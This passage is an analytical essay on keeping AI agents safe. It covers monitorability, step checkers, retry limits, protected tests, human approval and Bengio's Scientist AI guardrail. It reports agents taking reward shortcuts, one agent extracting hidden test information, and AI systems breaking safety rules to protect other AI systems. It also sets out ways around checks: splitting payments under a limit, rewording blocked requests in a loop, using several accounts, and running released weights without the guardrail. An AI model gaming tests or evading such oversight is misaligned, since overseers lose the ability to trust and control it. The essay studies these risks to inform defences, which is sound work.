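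OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But flags cover only the misbehaviour that the checker noticed. If, hypothetically, it caught 90 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 45 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models behaved equally badly. The real effect is probably smaller because a checker can also examine actions, but falling monitorability still makes it harder to know how much of the improvement is real.

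Astra's architecture adds to the concern. It reportedly uses a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and this extra computation leaves no text to read. According to Fortune (2026), critics mainly feared that other companies would extend the method until a model's reasoning was entirely opaque, not that it had already made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry standard. A readable loop in the scaffold would offer much less protection if most of the planning happened in an unreadable loop inside the network.

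### A core with no stake

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own goals. They think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and it doesn't know how the agent works. The model's weights also don't change during use, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

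Current coding agents don't meet the first condition. Codex starts its input with a description of the tools, the permissions and the folders the model may write to. Developers also train models inside agent loops, which gives the models extensive practice at acting as agents. The weights stay fixed during a run, but they change between versions according to how earlier runs turned out, so the core of a typical 2026 agent is no longer only a predictor. In Thaman's comparison of two models built from the same pretrained network, the one that went straight to reinforcement learning took shortcuts far more often.

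A developer could go back to a base model, but this would not fully restore the premise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) agrees that a model trained only on human text isn't goal-directed by itself, but adds that scaffolding can make it act in a goal-directed way and that it may imitate human deception and self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't help with the user's goal. This is a hypothesis, but it fits how base models work, because a network can write the actions of a character who cares about an outcome without caring about it itself.

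### Checking each step

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for effectiveness and danger. The program would block any plan that failed and prompt an investigation of the model that wrote it. They would accept a checker weaker than the agent, but Bengio and colleagues think the checker must be at least as capable, or the agent will get around it.

Which of them is right depends on what is being checked. Running unit tests takes much less ability than writing the program, so a weak checker can be enough. Judging whether an email will lead to harm requires predicting what its readers will do, and a checker weaker than the agent will miss things the agent anticipates.

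A strong checker can still miss harm that appears only when actions are considered together. For example, an agent allowed to make payments of up to $1,000 without approval could spend $36,000 in 40 payments of $900. A running total solves this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, a chatbot that gradually makes healthy users more vulnerable. Each reply might look acceptable, and there is no obvious total to track, so a checker would have to estimate the effect of the entire conversation.

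### Optimisation as the source of danger

The opposing argument is that the loop's search can be dangerous even if the predictor is not. Veedrac argues that danger comes from near-optimal answers and that agents are just a way to use them, which implies that a harmless predictor offers little protection if the loop searches hard. Selecting among the model's outputs at every step can in principle make an extremely rare sequence of steps common, even if the model has no goals. A well-behaved predictor makes bad outcomes rarer at the start, but the loop can undo much of that advantage.

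This is a strong argument against assuming that a predictor stays safe under any amount of selection, but a weaker argument that the model at the core makes no difference. A predictor starts near what people would do, and ten retries can't move it very far, whereas a system trained from scratch by reward has no tendency to start there. Someone can also switch off a scaffold's search or change its objective by editing a sentence, while a goal in the weights is hard to find and may take retraining to remove.

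A reasonable middle position is to accept loops that select mildly and avoid those that search hard. Taylor's quantilizer formalizes this idea. Developers have four main ways to keep a loop's selection mild, and each has drawbacks.

### Limits and their costs

**Limiting retries.** If an unacceptable outcome has probability *b* per attempt, *n* attempts produce it with probability at most *nb*. A developer who can tolerate a risk *r* should therefore allow at most

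$$n = \frac{r}{b}$$

attempts. With a tolerable risk of 1 in 10,000, a limit of 100 attempts requires *b* to be no more than one in a million. Testing that would take about three million runs without a single bad outcome, because the usual 95 percent upper bound after *N* clean runs is 3/*N*. This might be affordable for short answers but not for agent runs that last hours. The limit must also cover everyone who uses the system, since 1,000 users with 100 attempts each make 100,000 attempts. The cost in ability can be large too, since Brown and colleagues found correct solutions to far more software problems with 250 runs each than with one.

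**Protecting the success test.** Protecting the checking files was among the changes that removed most of the shortcuts in Thaman's tests, with little loss of completed tasks. It is the least burdensome of the four measures. But a test that the agent can't alter may still be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, swapped test results made all six models write worse programs. A scaffold should therefore let the model report a suspicious test to a person without letting it change the test. Protecting the files from changes also doesn't keep their contents secret. In one of METR's test runs, the agent used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. The scaffold may therefore also have to limit how much feedback it gives, which makes the loop less useful.

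**Selecting only among likely outputs.** A scaffold can discard candidates that are very improbable under the predictor and pick the best of the rest. It has to compare candidates of similar length, because any particular long text has a tiny probability. The probabilities should also come from a base model. If reinforcement learning has made a shortcut appear in 14 percent of runs, the trained model will give that shortcut a fairly high probability. Even a base model's likely outputs include common human mistakes and misconduct, and a series of likely steps can form a very unlikely sequence. The restriction also excludes unusual solutions, which are the reason for using a system like AlphaEvolve.

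Developers can have an agent ask a person for approval before it takes a step that can't be undone. If a run has 200 tool calls and a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. If only three are irreversible, reviewing those takes six minutes. This saving depends on recognising which steps are irreversible. Deleting a folder can be undone if a backup exists, but sending an email can't. Developers can reduce the number of irreversible steps by having the agent work on copies. A reviewer may still approve a step without understanding the steps that led to it.

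The four limits are most useful for short tasks whose outcomes someone can check. Companies have the most to gain from agents on long and difficult tasks, where the limits either have the greatest drawbacks or give the weakest guarantee.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed changing the predictor itself. Their Scientist AI would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which estimates the probability that an answer is true given a question. They consider an AI dangerous in the relevant sense only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. The design keeps intelligence, limits the ability to act to giving probabilities, and is meant to eliminate goals.

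The Scientist AI would differ from a language model mainly in estimating whether claims are true, instead of predicting the next token. Most text is evidence that somebody made a claim, so the training data would record "someone wrote X" as a fact, and the system would treat "X is true" as a hidden cause to estimate. It would therefore try to explain a person's threat or lie rather than continue it. It would also keep no memory between queries.

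The system could still help with research by estimating which experiment would most reduce the uncertainty between competing theories. People would run the experiment, and the result would go into the data for the next round. This is a loop, but people carry out the actions, and the system scores experiments by how much information they are expected to provide.

The 2026 paper adds a condition called consequence-invariant training, which requires that the training data be fixed and that the predictor not be rewarded or selected based on what happens when someone uses its predictions. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right each turn, partly in response to the system's forecast. A system trained on outcomes could learn forecasts that drive the number to 5 from either side. A predictor that satisfies the condition can't, because it would have to pull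 equally toward −5. The condition doesn't exclude every target, though, because the predictor could still pull the number toward zero, which is equally far from 5 and −5.

They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the chatbot example, 100 users each receive 100 risky replies. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

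The figure is an illustration that depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single false belief, for instance that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 held that belief, *R* could be close to one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute *R* or *C* in practice, and that experiments could refute a small value but not prove one. They specify what the data processing must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm.

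### If someone puts it in a loop

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having a program carry out the answers, and adding the new observations to the next question. They proposed using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail to withhold any answer with too high a probability of harm. They added that technical measures aren't enough and that the risk also requires laws and international treaties.

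The later paper says agency belongs in the scaffold, provided the scaffold's choices follow explicit rules that people can audit. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate controls verify the result. But the proof in the 2026 paper covers only the predictor, not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

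The guardrail compares the estimated probability of a harmful event *H* if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It withholds the answer when Δ reaches a threshold *α*. If *α* is 0.1, each released answer can raise the odds of harm by up to about 10 percent. If these increases compound over a loop of 100 answers, the odds can rise by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. A harm with a one-in-a-million chance would then have a chance of about 2 percent, even though every answer stayed below the threshold.

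Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can add up in this way, and suggest a risk budget for the whole run. A total budget of 1 for 100 answers allows 0.01 for each and keeps the odds from rising by more than a factor of 2.7. The stricter threshold will block more harmless answers, and the scaffold must keep a history for each user, even though the predictor has no memory. A user with several accounts could get around the budget by splitting the run between them.

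A determined user could also use a loop to reword a blocked request until the guardrail clears it. If the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful request in 1,000, a loop that tries 1,000 versions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. Cutting off users after a few blocked requests would help.

All of this assumes that someone runs the guardrail. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check every round of a user's loop. Once the weights are public or stolen, users can leave the guardrail out, and the economic pressure to wrap predictors in agent loops makes it likely that somebody will. So the technical answer is reasonable for a hosted system, but only the laws and treaties can restrain a released one.

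Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, together with its guardrails, would be a good starting point for building an agent with stronger guarantees. Its advantage over today's agents would be a checker not trained to please users or to earn rewards for outcomes. The full design is a long-term plan. In the short term, they propose building the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which would already have gone through the imitation and reward training that the Scientist AI is meant to avoid.
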